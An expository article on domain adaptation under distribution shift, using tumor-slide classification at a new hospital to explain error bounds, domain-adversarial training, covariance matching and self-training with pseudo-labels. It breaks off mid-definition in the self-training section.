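# Does unlabeled target data beat standard training? Domain adaptation, self-training and test-time adaptation under distribution shift

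## Source data, target data and standard training

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that deals with models trained in one setting and used in another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembled ten datasets in which training and test examples come from different places, times or groups. In one of them, a typical case from medical imaging, a model has to decide whether a small square patch of a lymph-node slide from a breast cancer patient contains tumor. The training set, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) describes it, has 302,436 patches from 30 slides at three hospitals. The test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at a fourth hospital. That hospital has different patients and different methods of staining tissue and capturing images, and earlier work on similar slides points to staining as the main source of variation.

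The new hospital has plenty of slides but few labels. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) note that hospitals accumulate slide images in normal operation, while labeling them requires painstaking work by expert pathologists. Their extended benchmark adds about 600,000 unlabeled patches from the new hospital. The practical question behind domain adaptation is whether such patches can make the classifier more accurate at that hospital, and by how much.

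The labeled patches from the three original hospitals are the source data, and the unlabeled patches from the new hospital are the target data. A domain is a group of examples collected under the same conditions. Here each hospital is a domain, while in other problems a domain might be one camera or one country.

The ordinary way to train a classifier makes no use of target data. Given n labeled source examples, where x is an input and y its label, one looks for the model f with the lowest average loss:

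$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i)$$

The loss L measures how far a prediction is from the label. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss on labeled source data, and the result is called the source-only model. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* that the average loss over a large training sample comes close to the expected loss on new examples from the same distribution. If the new examples come from another distribution, the model may still do well, but its low training loss is no longer a reason to expect it.

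Most practitioners start from a backbone, a network already trained on a large general collection such as the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet. They put a new classifier on top and fine-tune the network, which means they continue training it on the labels for their own task. In most of the comparisons relevant here, standard training means fine-tuning a backbone on source data alone.

Standard training also usually includes data augmentation, which randomly alters each input in ways that should not change its label, such as shifting colors or blanking out part of an image. In tumor slides, random color changes resemble differences in staining, so a model can learn to ignore some of the variation between hospitals without seeing a slide from the new one. The technique depends on knowing which changes preserve the label. Cropping a photograph of a wheat field can cut off the wheat heads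 that a detector should find, and researchers have far fewer reliable alterations for text and molecules.

### What data are available, and when

Research on distribution shift falls into several settings, which differ in what the developer has at hand when adjusting the model.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | When the model is trained or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Labeled, often from several domains | None | Before use |
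| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labeled | Unlabeled, collected in advance | Before use |
| Source-free adaptation | None, only the trained model | Unlabeled, collected in advance | After source training, before use |
| Test-time adaptation | None, only the trained model | Unlabeled inputs as they arrive | During use |

If the developers of the tumor classifier have only the slides from the three original hospitals, their problem is domain generalization. If they also have the new hospital's archive, they can train on both collections together, which is unsupervised domain adaptation. But the original hospitals may release the model without their slides. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) lists bandwidth, privacy and profit among the reasons for distributing a model without its training data, and adds that reprocessing the source data may take too much computation. The new hospital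 could then adapt the model to its archive (source-free adaptation) or update the model as it processes each day's slides (test-time adaptation).

Papers name these settings differently. *Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) separates methods that need target data collected in advance from methods that adapt only during inference, whereas *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) calls both test-time adaptation. Because the names vary, readers comparing results have to check what data each method received. Standard training needs only labeled source data, so it can serve as the baseline in all four settings.

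### Kinds of shift

Source and target data can differ in several ways, and a remedy for one difference can be useless or harmful for another. The joint probability of input x and label y, p(x, y), factors as p(x)p(y | x), the frequency of an input times the probability of a label given that input, or as p(y)p(x | y), the frequency of a class times the distribution of inputs within it. Any of these factors can differ between source and target data.

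Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x) stays the same. For example, the new hospital's stain colors its slides differently, but a pathologist would give any patch the same label at either hospital.

Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change but the appearance of each class, p(x | y), stays the same. A referral center that receives suspicious cases from a whole region would see a higher proportion of tumors than a screening clinic, although tumors look the same in both. Koh and colleagues balanced tumor and normal patches in their hospital data, so the data have no label shift. In practice, hospital data are not balanced this way, and correcting for changed proportions is a separate problem.

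In subpopulation shift, every group in the test data also occurs in the training data, but in a different proportion. If the data are treated as a mixture of domains, only the mixture weights change. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a model that recognizes land use in satellite images was trained on far fewer images of Africa than of the Americas. It reached 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. The usual aim is high accuracy on the group where the model does worst, because a good average can hide a bad result for a small group.

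In the hardest case, the relation between input and label, p(y | x), changes. One reviewer in the benchmark's Amazon data complained that a pair of shoes faded very quickly but gave it five stars. Another customer could write the same sentence and give three. A model that predicts stars from text would then have identical inputs with different correct answers, and it could not learn of the difference from more unlabeled reviews by the second customer.

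Real shifts mix these types. For example, wildlife cameras differ in light, background and vegetation, and in the relative numbers of each species they photograph.

### Two worlds with the same data

Unlabeled target data show which inputs occur at the new hospital, but they cannot determine the labels without a further assumption. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives a geometric example that is easy to apply to slides.

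Suppose patches visibly differ only in whether their cells are dense or sparse and whether their stain is pale or dark. At the source hospitals, every dense patch is pale and contains tumor, and every sparse patch is dark and normal. At the new hospital, dense patches are dark and sparse patches are pale. Consider two possible worlds, A and B, where density determines the label in A and stain determines it in B.

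| | Source: dense, pale | Source: sparse, dark | Target: dense, dark | Target: sparse, pale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A (density decides) | Tumor | Normal | Tumor | Normal |
| World B (stain decides) | Tumor | Normal | Normal | Tumor |

Worlds A and B have the same labeled source data and the same unlabeled target inputs, so any training procedure produces the same classifier in both. But every target patch has opposite labels in the two worlds, so each prediction is right in exactly one of them. The classifier's target error rates in A and B therefore add up to 100%, however many unlabeled patches are used in training, and in at least one world its error rate is 50% or more.

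A pathologist would confidently choose density, but that choice relies on knowledge from outside the data. Assuming covariate shift does not help either, since in each world one fixed rule labels the patches of all hospitals. The assumption is powerful only if the source data also cover the target inputs, so that the source labels show the rule directly. Here they do not, because no source patch is both dense and dark.

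The two hospitals differ greatly, but a classifier trained on the source can fail on the target even when their inputs are almost alike. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which points lie along a line at small equal steps. Every odd-numbered point belongs to the source and has label 0, and every even-numbered point belongs to the target and has label 1. The source and target inputs interleave so finely that simple tests on intervals of the line can hardly distinguish them, and one fixed rule labels all the points, so covariate shift holds. Yet a threshold classifier that is perfect on the source is wrong on nearly every target point, and no classifier under consideration is accurate on both domains. The paper proves that covariate shift combined with only one of two further conditions, similar inputs or a shared accurate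 classifier, does not guarantee success for any algorithm that sees no target labels.

This construction is artificial, and nobody expects hospitals to alternate labels along a line. But the paper also makes a practical point about coverage. When the space of possible inputs is much larger than either sample, as it is with images, the same input will hardly ever appear in both, so an assumption about how identical inputs are labeled rarely applies. One also has to assume something about how similar inputs are labeled.

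Unlabeled data alone also cannot show whether adaptation has worked. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that one can determine the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if the assumptions about the shift also determine p(y | x) in the target domain. In this sense, estimating accuracy is as hard as finding the best classifier. They also showed that the same data can fit both covariate shift and label shift but imply a different error rate under each.

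In the following example, a new hospital's unlabeled slides fit covariate shift and label shift equally well, but the two assumptions give different shares of tumor. Suppose half of the source patches are tumor, and 80% of tumor patches and 20% of normal patches have crowded nuclei. At the new hospital, 68% of all patches have crowded nuclei. Under covariate shift, a crowded patch is still tumor with probability 0.8 and an uncrowded one with probability 0.2, so the share of tumor is 0.68 × 0.8 + 0.32 × 0.2, or about 61%. Under label shift, the share of tumor, t, must satisfy 0.8t + 0.2(1 − t) = 0.68, which gives 80%.

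However, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which unlabeled target examples provably help, because they allow a much smaller labeled source sample. These results rely on strong assumptions, and the total number of examples still grows with the size of the input space. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the hardness result holds even for problems so simple that one labeled target example is enough to identify a perfect classifier. When a few target labels are available, they can be more useful than a very large unlabeled collection.

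Every adaptation method must therefore add an assumption, such as that inputs with similar features share a label across hospitals, or that the source-only model is right often enough to learn from its own predictions. Standard training also assumes that the rule learned from the source applies unchanged to the target. Comparing an adaptation method with standard training on held-out labeled target examples tests whether the added assumption helped on that shift.

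### A fair comparison

Such a test is informative only if the methods differ little except in their use of target data. Sagawa and colleagues gave all methods, including standard training, the same augmentation, the same labeled examples and the benchmark's default networks. In their experiments, augmentation raised the accuracy of standard training at the new hospital from 70.8% to 82.0% without any target data. If they had augmented the images only for the adaptation methods, this 11-point gain could have been mistaken for a benefit of using target data.

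The backbone needs the same care, since a newer one may raise accuracy on its own. Computation does too, because some forms of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, train a network to completion several times, and a baseline trained once with a quick search for settings is a weak comparison. Repeated runs also matter. With augmentation, the results of standard training at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions.

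The subtlest difficulty is tuning, because adaptation methods have more adjustable settings than standard training. Choosing those settings by accuracy on labeled target examples would use the labels that the method is supposed to do without. Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method, including standard training, on labeled data from separate validation domains, which for the tumor task means another hospital. This keeps the target labels out, but a developer with labels only from the source hospitals would not have such validation data.

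Even a fair difference in accuracy needs a scale. The target-supervised bound is the accuracy of a model trained with labels for the target data, and it indicates roughly how much those labels would have been worth. The relative gain expresses an improvement as a share of that distance:

$$\text{relative gain} = \frac{\text{adapted} - \text{source-only}}{\text{target-supervised} - \text{source-only}}$$

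Sagawa and colleagues classified land use in satellite images and measured accuracy in the region where it was lowest. The source-only model reached 34.8%, the best adaptation method 37.8%, and a model trained with the target labels 58.7%. Adaptation therefore gained 3.0 of the 23.9 percentage points that target labels gained, a relative gain of about 13%.

The bound is an informal reference, since more labels or a better backbone would raise it, and a method could in principle exceed it. The relative gain also becomes unstable when the gap between the source-only model and the model with target labels is small. On the Amazon reviews, these models scored 54.2% and 56.4% in accuracy for the reviewers whose ratings were hardest to predict. Further pretraining on unlabeled reviews gave 53.9%, a relative gain of minus 14%, but the loss of 0.3 points is smaller than the ordinary variation between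 runs.

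## Making source and target features indistinguishable

A widely used family of adaptation methods assumes that a classifier will also work on the target if its input features look the same in both domains. Features are domain-invariant if nobody can tell from them whether an example came from the source or the target. In the tumor task, a network that encodes cell shape and density but ignores stain color would produce similar features for patches from every hospital, so a classifier trained on the labeled patches should also work on the unlabeled ones.

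### A bound on target error

The usual justification for this approach is a theorem by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to every classifier h in a chosen class H, for example all networks with a certain architecture. Apart from a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the unlabeled samples grow, the theorem states that

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

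The left side is the error rate of h on the target. The first term on the right, the error rate on the source, is easy to estimate from labeled source examples.

The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the source and target distributions differ, as far as classifiers in H can detect. Two classifiers in H may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between these rates over all pairs. Disagreement does not depend on the true labels, so unlabeled data are enough to estimate the divergence. In practice, one trains another classifier to distinguish source from target inputs. If its error rate on equal numbers of each is e, half the divergence is about 1 − 2e. This value is 0 when the error rate is 50% (chance), 0.3 when it is 35%, and 1 when the classifier separates the domains perfectly.

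The last term, λ, is the joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H}\,[\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)]$$

If λ is large, no classifier in H does well in both domains, so we cannot expect training on source labels to produce a good target classifier.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the classifier that reaches the minimum. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree at most ½d(S, T) more often on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d(S, T), plus the source and target errors of h\*, which sum to λ.

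Computing λ requires target labels because it includes a target error. In the earlier example with dense and sparse patches, suppose H contains only rules based on cell density. In world A, where density determines the label, λ is 0. In world B, where stain determines it, any density rule that is right at the source hospitals is wrong at the new one, so λ is 1. Both worlds produce the same labeled source data and unlabeled target data, so no estimate from these data can distinguish the two values of λ.

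Ben-David and colleagues regard a small λ as the most relevant case for domain adaptation. If λ is small, the remaining terms are the source error and the divergence, and a developer can measure both. The obvious next step is to train a network whose features keep both small.

### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a training procedure. Their network, DANN, has an encoder that converts an input into features, a class head that predicts the label from the features, and a domain head that predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target. Each training step proceeds as follows:

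1. The encoder computes features for some labeled source examples and some unlabeled target examples.
2. The class head predicts labels for the source examples, and a loss L<sub>y</sub> measures its errors.
3. The domain head predicts the domain of all the examples, and a loss L<sub>d</sub> measures its errors. This takes no annotation, because the developer knows which collection each example came from.
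4. The class head changes so as to lower L<sub>y</sub>, and the domain head changes so as to lower L<sub>d</sub>.
5. The encoder changes so as to lower L<sub>y</sub> and raise L<sub>d</sub>.

The procedure is adversarial because the encoder and the domain head push L<sub>d</sub> in opposite directions. With n source and n′ target examples, the whole objective is

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{source}} L_y \;-\; \alpha\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{source}} L_d + \frac{1}{n'}\sum_{\text{target}} L_d\right)$$

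The encoder and the class head minimize E, while the domain head maximizes it, which is the same as minimizing the domain head's own loss. The weight α sets how much matching the domains matters relative to classifying the source data correctly.

Ordinary training software only minimizes, so Ganin and colleagues placed a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain head. When the network computes predictions, this layer leaves the features unchanged. When the software works backward through the network to find out how each parameter affects the loss, the layer multiplies the result by −1. The encoder's parameters θ then change by

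$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_y}{\partial \theta} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta}\right)$$

where μ is the step size. With a plus sign before α, the update would make the domains easier to distinguish. With the minus sign, if the domain head relies on stain color, the update weakens the trace of stain color in the features, unless the class head also needs it. After training, the developer discards the domain head.

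Ganin and colleagues illustrated the effect with points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The target data formed the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees, without labels. A standard network with 15 hidden units classified the source points correctly but misclassified some target points, while DANN with the same architecture classified both sets perfectly.

Gains were larger on MNIST-M, a benchmark of handwritten digits laid over random photographs, with plain digits as the source. According to Johansson and colleagues, earlier studies reached more than 55% accuracy with source data alone, more than 80% when unlabeled target images were added, and more than 95% with target labels. Taking these round numbers at face value, the unlabeled images closed about 60% of the gap between source-only training and training with target labels (25 of 40 points). The method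 suits this shift because the background photographs reveal the domain but carry no information about the label.

### Matching covariances and means

An adversarial domain head is one way of measuring the difference between two sets of features, but a formula can do the job too. Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, added the following penalty to the classification loss of a neural network:

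$$L_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4k^2}\,\lVert C_S - C_T \rVert_F^2$$

Here k is the number of features, C<sub>S</sub> and C<sub>T</sub> are the covariance matrices of the source and target features, and the squared double bars stand for the sum of the squared differences between their entries. This penalty ignores feature means, so a constant offset between the domains doesn't increase it. Adding the squared distance between the source and target means makes the loss match means as well as covariances.

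Sun and Saenko tested the covariance penalty on Office, a set of photographs of 31 kinds of object from Amazon, a digital SLR camera or a webcam. Across the six pairs of source and target, average accuracy rose from 70.1% with fine-tuning on the source alone to 72.1% with the penalty. The largest gain, from 61.6% to 66.4%, came with Amazon as the source and the webcam as the target. For that pair, the distance between the source and target covariances was at least 100 times smaller with the penalty than without it, but accuracy rose by only about five points.

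Two sets of features can have the same means and covariances and still be easy to distinguish. For example, suppose a feature is −1 or +1 with equal probability in the source and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 in the target. Both penalties are zero, but a domain classifier would quickly learn that values near 0 occur only in the target. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limit but reports that the method works fairly well in practice.

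Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel function to implicitly expand each feature vector into many more quantities, such as squares and products of the features, and measures the distance between the two domains' averages of these quantities. Sun and Saenko describe their penalty as similar to MMD with a polynomial kernel. On Office, a method that matched plain averages in one layer (DDC) reached 70.6%, and one that used several kernels (DAN) reached 71.3%.

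### From matched features to correct labels

All of these methods rest on one argument:

1. The classifier has a low error rate on the source features.
2. The source and target features have the same distribution.
3. Therefore, the classifier has a low error rate on the target features.

A developer can check the two premises with the available data, but they do not imply the conclusion, which also requires that the same features correspond to the same label in both domains. In terms of the bound, λ must be small for classifiers that use only the features, and neither the DANN loss nor the CORAL loss measures this.

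Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave a counterexample with inputs on a line. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 below 1.5. A single rule that assigns label 1 to everything between −0.5 and 1.5 classifies every input in both domains correctly, so λ is 0 for the raw inputs.

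An encoder that adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input spreads both sets of features evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain head could do better than chance. But label 1 belongs to the upper half of the source features and the lower half of the target features. Any classifier is therefore right at each point in exactly one domain, and its source and target error rates sum to 100%. A classifier with no source errors gets every target example wrong.

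A different encoder would have solved the problem. It also adds 1 to source inputs, but it replaces each target input x with 2 − x, which reverses the order of the target inputs. The table shows how both encoders transform four inputs.

| Input | Domain | True label | Feature, target shifted | Feature, target reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | Source | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | Source | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
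| 1.2 | Target | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.8 | Target | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The rule "label 1 above 0.5" is always right on the source, and it is also always right on the reversed target but always wrong on the shifted one. The two encoders have the same source error and the same evenly spread features, so DANN's objective has the same value for both. Which encoder training reaches depends on the network's architecture and starting point, and unlabeled target data cannot determine it.

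The failure occurs because the encoder merges inputs that need different labels. For example, it maps both −0.2 and 1.8 to 0.8. Johansson and colleagues analyzed this loss of information in general. Any classifier of the features, combined with the encoder, is also a classifier of the raw inputs, but many classifiers of the raw inputs are no longer possible once the encoder has dropped information. The joint error of the best classifier, λ, can therefore stay the same or rise, but not fall. Training to match features lowers the divergence in the bound but may also raise λ unobserved.

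In the tumor example, an encoder that keeps density and discards stain matches the hospitals' feature distributions perfectly and has no source error. Stain is a nuisance in world A, but it is the only thing that determines the label in world B. Assuming covariate shift does not help, because even if one rule connects inputs to labels at all hospitals, there may be no single rule that connects the encoder's features to labels.

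Johansson and colleagues suggest keeping the encoder close to invertible, for instance by also training a decoder to reconstruct the input from the features. This should limit the damage, but it works against the method's purpose, because a fully invertible encoder preserves stain along with everything else and cannot make domains overlap if their inputs do not.

### When one domain has more positive cases

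Swapped classes are a risk of feature matching. A difference in class proportions makes some error unavoidable. Suppose 50% of source cases and 80% of target cases are positive, and the encoder has made the feature distributions identical. Any classifier that uses only these features must then predict "positive" equally often in both domains. Call that share q. If a classifier predicts 50 positives among 100 cases and 80 are truly positive, it must miss at least 30 of them. In general, the error rate is at least the difference between the predicted and the true share of positives, so

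$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \ge |q - 0.5| + |0.8 - q| \ge 0.3$$

A classifier that is perfect on the source has q = 0.5 and a target error of at least 30%. With q = 0.65, the error is at least 15% in each domain. These bounds hold for encoders of any size, as long as the features match exactly.

Standard training doesn't require the source and target feature distributions to match. If positive cases are more common in the target but look the same in both domains, a source-only model can be accurate in both, and its features will fall into the positive region more often in the target. Forcing the distributions to match would then introduce errors that the source-only model didn't make. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) constructs another case in which feature matching does worse than random guessing while a model trained only on the source transfers well.

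Zhao and colleagues proved a lower limit on the sum of the two error rates that also covers features that match imperfectly. Their limit is looser than the direct count. For proportions of 50% and 80% with perfect matching, it is only about 4 points. The direct count also extends to imperfect matching. If the feature distributions differ enough for the predicted share of positives to differ by 10 points, the errors must still sum to at least 20 points.

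Zhao and colleagues then trained DANN to transfer between three collections of digit images (MNIST, USPS and SVHN) that contain the ten digits in different proportions. In all four source-target pairs they tested, target accuracy rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory, but the collections also differ in appearance, so gradual mixing of similar-looking digits could contribute to the decline. Whatever the cause, a developer would need target labels to find the peak.

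Johansson and colleagues isolated the effect of class proportions more cleanly. They used plain MNIST digits for both source and target, then removed more and more digit classes from the target. The digits looked the same in both domains, so standard training should have worked well, but DANN got steadily worse with each removal. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped while the class proportions were similar, but as they diverged it eventually did no better than a source-only model.

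To check whether the encoder had lost the information needed to recognize the digits, they also froze DANN's encoder and trained a new prediction function on its features with target labels. The resulting model was almost as accurate as one trained fully on the target. In these experiments, the features still separated the digits, and the errors arose because the source-trained classifier gave them the wrong labels. The information loss that Johansson and colleagues describe in theory is therefore a possible cause of failure, but it does not explain this one.

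### Matching classes or coverage

One response is to match features class by class, so that source tumors resemble target tumors and normal source tissue resembles normal target tissue. The class proportions can then differ between source and target, because the overall feature distributions don't have to be equal. If the true target labels were known, this would also prevent tumors in one domain from being matched with normal tissue in the other.

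But the target labels are missing, so methods usually substitute the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels. Source and target features can then appear to match perfectly within each class even when every target prediction is wrong. In the example with the shifted target, the rule "label 1 above 0.5" gives every target input the wrong pseudo-label. Yet the target features with pseudo-label 1 are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, exactly like the source features with true label 1, and those with pseudo-label 0 likewise match the source features with true label 0.

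*Invariant Risk Minimization* raises an objection to class-by-class matching that applies even with correct labels. Suppose the new hospital sees more advanced tumors, but one rule based on the raw inputs identifies both early and advanced tumors at every hospital. Tumor patches are still distributed differently at the new hospital, so matching would push the encoder to discard whatever separates early from advanced tumors. The method suits label shift, in which each class keeps its appearance, but can do harm under covariate shift.

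Another response is to relax the matching. A classifier needs enough source examples in a region of feature space to learn the right rule there, but source and target examples do not have to be equally common. Johansson and colleagues therefore proposed a penalty that measures coverage. It counts target features only where the source density is below a threshold and the target density is higher. In the 50/80 example, positive and negative cases can form separate clusters that both domains occupy, and the penalty is then zero even though the clusters differ in size between domains.

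A source distribution can be closer to the target by ordinary distance measures and still cover less of it. Johansson and colleagues compare a problem in which the source covers the whole target, so every kind of target input has source labels, with one in which part of the target lies outside the source. MMD is smaller for the second problem, whereas their coverage penalty is 0 for the first and 0.33 for the second.

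Their bound on target error combines this penalty with the source error, weighted toward source examples in regions that are common in the target. Such reweighting can also correct for changed class proportions, but it becomes unstable when a few source examples receive very large weights. The bound's third term is for information that the encoder has lost, which nobody can observe without target labels. In the swapped-class example, the shifted features have perfect coverage, so relaxed matching does not detect that failure either.

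### Newer error bounds

Work from 2025 and 2026 has tightened such guarantees but still needs an assumption about the joint error. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) estimates how badly a given classifier could do on the target. Following a method by Rosenfeld and Garg, it trains a second network, the critic, to agree with the classifier on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. If the trained critic still disagrees little with the classifier on the target, the classifier is probably safe to use there. The bound adds the source error, the critic's extra disagreement on the target, a sampling term and λ.

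Mishra and Liu note that computing λ requires target labels, so they assume that one labeling rule holds in both domains and set λ to zero. Their contribution is to discount disagreement where source and target overlap, since the source labels already show what the classifier should predict there. They report tighter bounds than the earlier method on several real datasets, with similar reliability.

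The tumor patches show why the assumption must hold for the features that the critic uses. If the classifier relies on density, a critic with access to the raw inputs can choose the stain rule, which agrees with the classifier on every source patch and disagrees on every target patch. The bound is then 100%, which is correct in both worlds but useless as an estimate. A critic that receives only features without stain information finds no extra disagreement, because these features have the same distribution in both domains. The bound then falls to 0%, even though the true error in world B is 100%.

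Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes a different part of the classical bound. The new quantity, shift multiaccuracy error, compares a classifier h with every alternative f in a class F. It asks how much more often h disagrees with f on target inputs than f is wrong on the source, and takes the largest such difference:

$$\text{SMAE}(h) = \max_{f \in F}\,\big(\Pr_T[h \ne f] - \varepsilon_S(f)\big)$$

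The target error of h is at most SMAE(h) + λ, with no separate term for the source error of h. Leaving out that term matters when even the best classifier makes mistakes. Suppose source and target are identical and the best classifier errs on 10% of cases. The classical bound for that classifier is 30%, the sum of its 10% source error and a joint error of 20%. The new approach can guarantee 20%, apart from sampling error.

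A developer can estimate SMAE from labeled source data and unlabeled target data, so Stavropoulos proposes it as a training objective. In the tumor example, let F contain the density rule and the stain rule, which are both perfect on the source but disagree on every target patch. A classifier that follows the density rule has an SMAE of 1, while one that picks between the two rules by coin flip has an SMAE of 0.5, the lowest possible value. Since λ is 0 for this F in both worlds, the coin flip is guaranteed to have at most 50% target error, and no method without target labels can guarantee a lower error in both. If F contained only the density rule, following it would have an SMAE of 0, but λ would be 1 in world B, making the guarantee uninformative there.

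## Training on the model's own predictions

Self-training uses the current model to label the target data and then trains on these pseudo-labels as if a pathologist had supplied them, without explicitly aligning source and target features. If the source-only model already recognizes most tumors at the new hospital, its predictions are a large set of labels for that hospital's data, some of them wrong. The method helps only if training removes more mistakes than it adds.

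### Three algorithms

Three widely used algorithms, Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student, add a loss on the target data to the usual loss on the source labels. In the versions that Sagawa and colleagues implemented for image classification, all three minimize

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{source}} L\big(f(x_{\text{strong}}),\, y\big) \;+\; \frac{\beta}{n'}\sum_{\text{target}} m\,L\big(f(x_{\text{strong}}),\, \tilde{y}\big)$$

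Here ỹ is the pseudo-label, β is the weight of the target data, and m is 1 if a target example counts and 0 if the algorithm skips it. The strongly augmented copy x<sub>strong</sub> has undergone a random flip, two further random operations such as a rotation or a change of contrast, and the blanking out of one region. A weakly augmented copy, x<sub>weak</sub>, differs from the original at most by a horizontal flip. The algorithms get their pseudo-labels from different models and different copies:

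$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Pseudo-Label:}\quad & \tilde{y} = \arg\max_k f_k(x_{\text{strong}}) \\
\text{FixMatch:}\quad & \tilde{y} = \arg\max_k f_k(x_{\text{weak}}) \\
\text{Noisy Student:}\quad & \tilde{y} = \arg\max_k f^{\text{teacher}}_k(x_{\text{weak}})
\end{aligned}$$

The expression arg max<sub>k</sub> picks the class k to which the model gives the highest score.

Lee proposed the simplest of the three methods in *Pseudo-Label*. The model labels a batch of target examples, takes one training step, and labels the next batch with its updated weights. Because most early labels are wrong, β starts at 0 and rises steadily, over the first 40% of training in the benchmark's version. Lee's algorithm used no augmentation. Sagawa and colleagues added it, along with a confidence threshold τ tuned between 0.7 and 0.95. An example counts only if the model assigns its top class a probability of at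 least τ.

FixMatch also recomputes its labels in every batch and applies a confidence threshold, but it takes each label from a weakly augmented copy of the example and trains on a strongly augmented copy. It keeps β constant, but the target loss still starts small because few predictions pass the threshold at first, and it grows as the model becomes more confident.

Noisy Student changes its labels far less often:

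1. A teacher model trains on the labeled source data until it converges.
2. The teacher labels every target example, and these labels stay fixed.
3. A student model trains to convergence on the source labels and the pseudo-labels together. It receives strongly augmented inputs, and a dropout layer randomly switches off half of its final features at each step.
4. The student becomes the new teacher, and the cycle repeats from step 2.

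Sagawa and colleagues ran two such cycles. Noisy Student has no confidence threshold, so m is always 1, and β is also 1.

### How a model can learn from labels it already predicts

Training a model on its own predictions can improve it, even though the process looks circular. Suppose a model gives a target patch a 70% probability of tumor, so the pseudo-label is "tumor". The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the label, is then 0.36 and would reach 0 only at 100%. Training therefore raises the probability by changing weights that also affect other patches. If many of the patches that the model confidently labels as tumor share a texture that was rare at the source hospitals, the model learns to associate this texture with tumor. It may then recognize other tumor patches in which the original signs are faint.

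Lee says the method has the same effect as entropy regularization, which penalizes uncertain predictions. If the boundary between two classes runs through a dense cluster of target examples, many predictions are uncertain, so the penalty pushes the boundary toward a region with few examples. This helps when the classes form separate clusters, but otherwise the model can become more confident without becoming more accurate.

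Augmentation adds a second source of learning. A model might give the weakly augmented copy of a patch a 95% probability of tumor but give a recolored copy only 55%. FixMatch uses the prediction for the first copy as the label for the second, which trains the model to ignore the change of color. The noise in Noisy Student has a similar purpose, because a student given the same clean inputs as its teacher could reproduce the teacher's labels exactly, including the mistakes.

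### Scattered errors and shared errors

Whether consistency training corrects a wrong pseudo-label depends on the pseudo-labels of similar examples. Suppose the new hospital has 1,000 tumor patches in 100 groups of ten, and the patches in each group are so alike that augmentation can turn one into another. If a student gives every patch in a group the same label and matches as many of the teacher's pseudo-labels as possible, it assigns each group its majority pseudo-label.

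| Teacher's wrong labels | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 patches in every group | 20% | 0% |
| All 10 patches in 20 groups, none in the other 80 | 20% | 20% |
| 6 of 10 patches in every group | 60% | 100% |

In the first row, eight of the ten labels in every group are correct, so the student learns the majority label and overrides the two errors. The teacher in the second row has the same error rate, but it mislabels a whole subgroup, such as all patches with a very dark stain. The student can then match every pseudo-label and make perfectly consistent predictions, so its loss doesn't reveal the errors. A confidence threshold would help only if the teacher were less confident on the dark patches. In the third row, most labels are wrong, and self-training makes the model worse.

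Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this intuition into a guarantee. They call two inputs neighbors if augmentation plus a tiny perturbation can bring them to the same point. For a set V of inputs from class i, let N(V) be the set of all neighbors of its members, and let P<sub>i</sub> give the share of the class that a set contains. The class satisfies (a, c)-expansion, with c greater than 1, if

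$$P_i(N(V)) \ge \min\{c\,P_i(V),\, 1\} \quad \text{for every } V \text{ with } P_i(V) \le a$$

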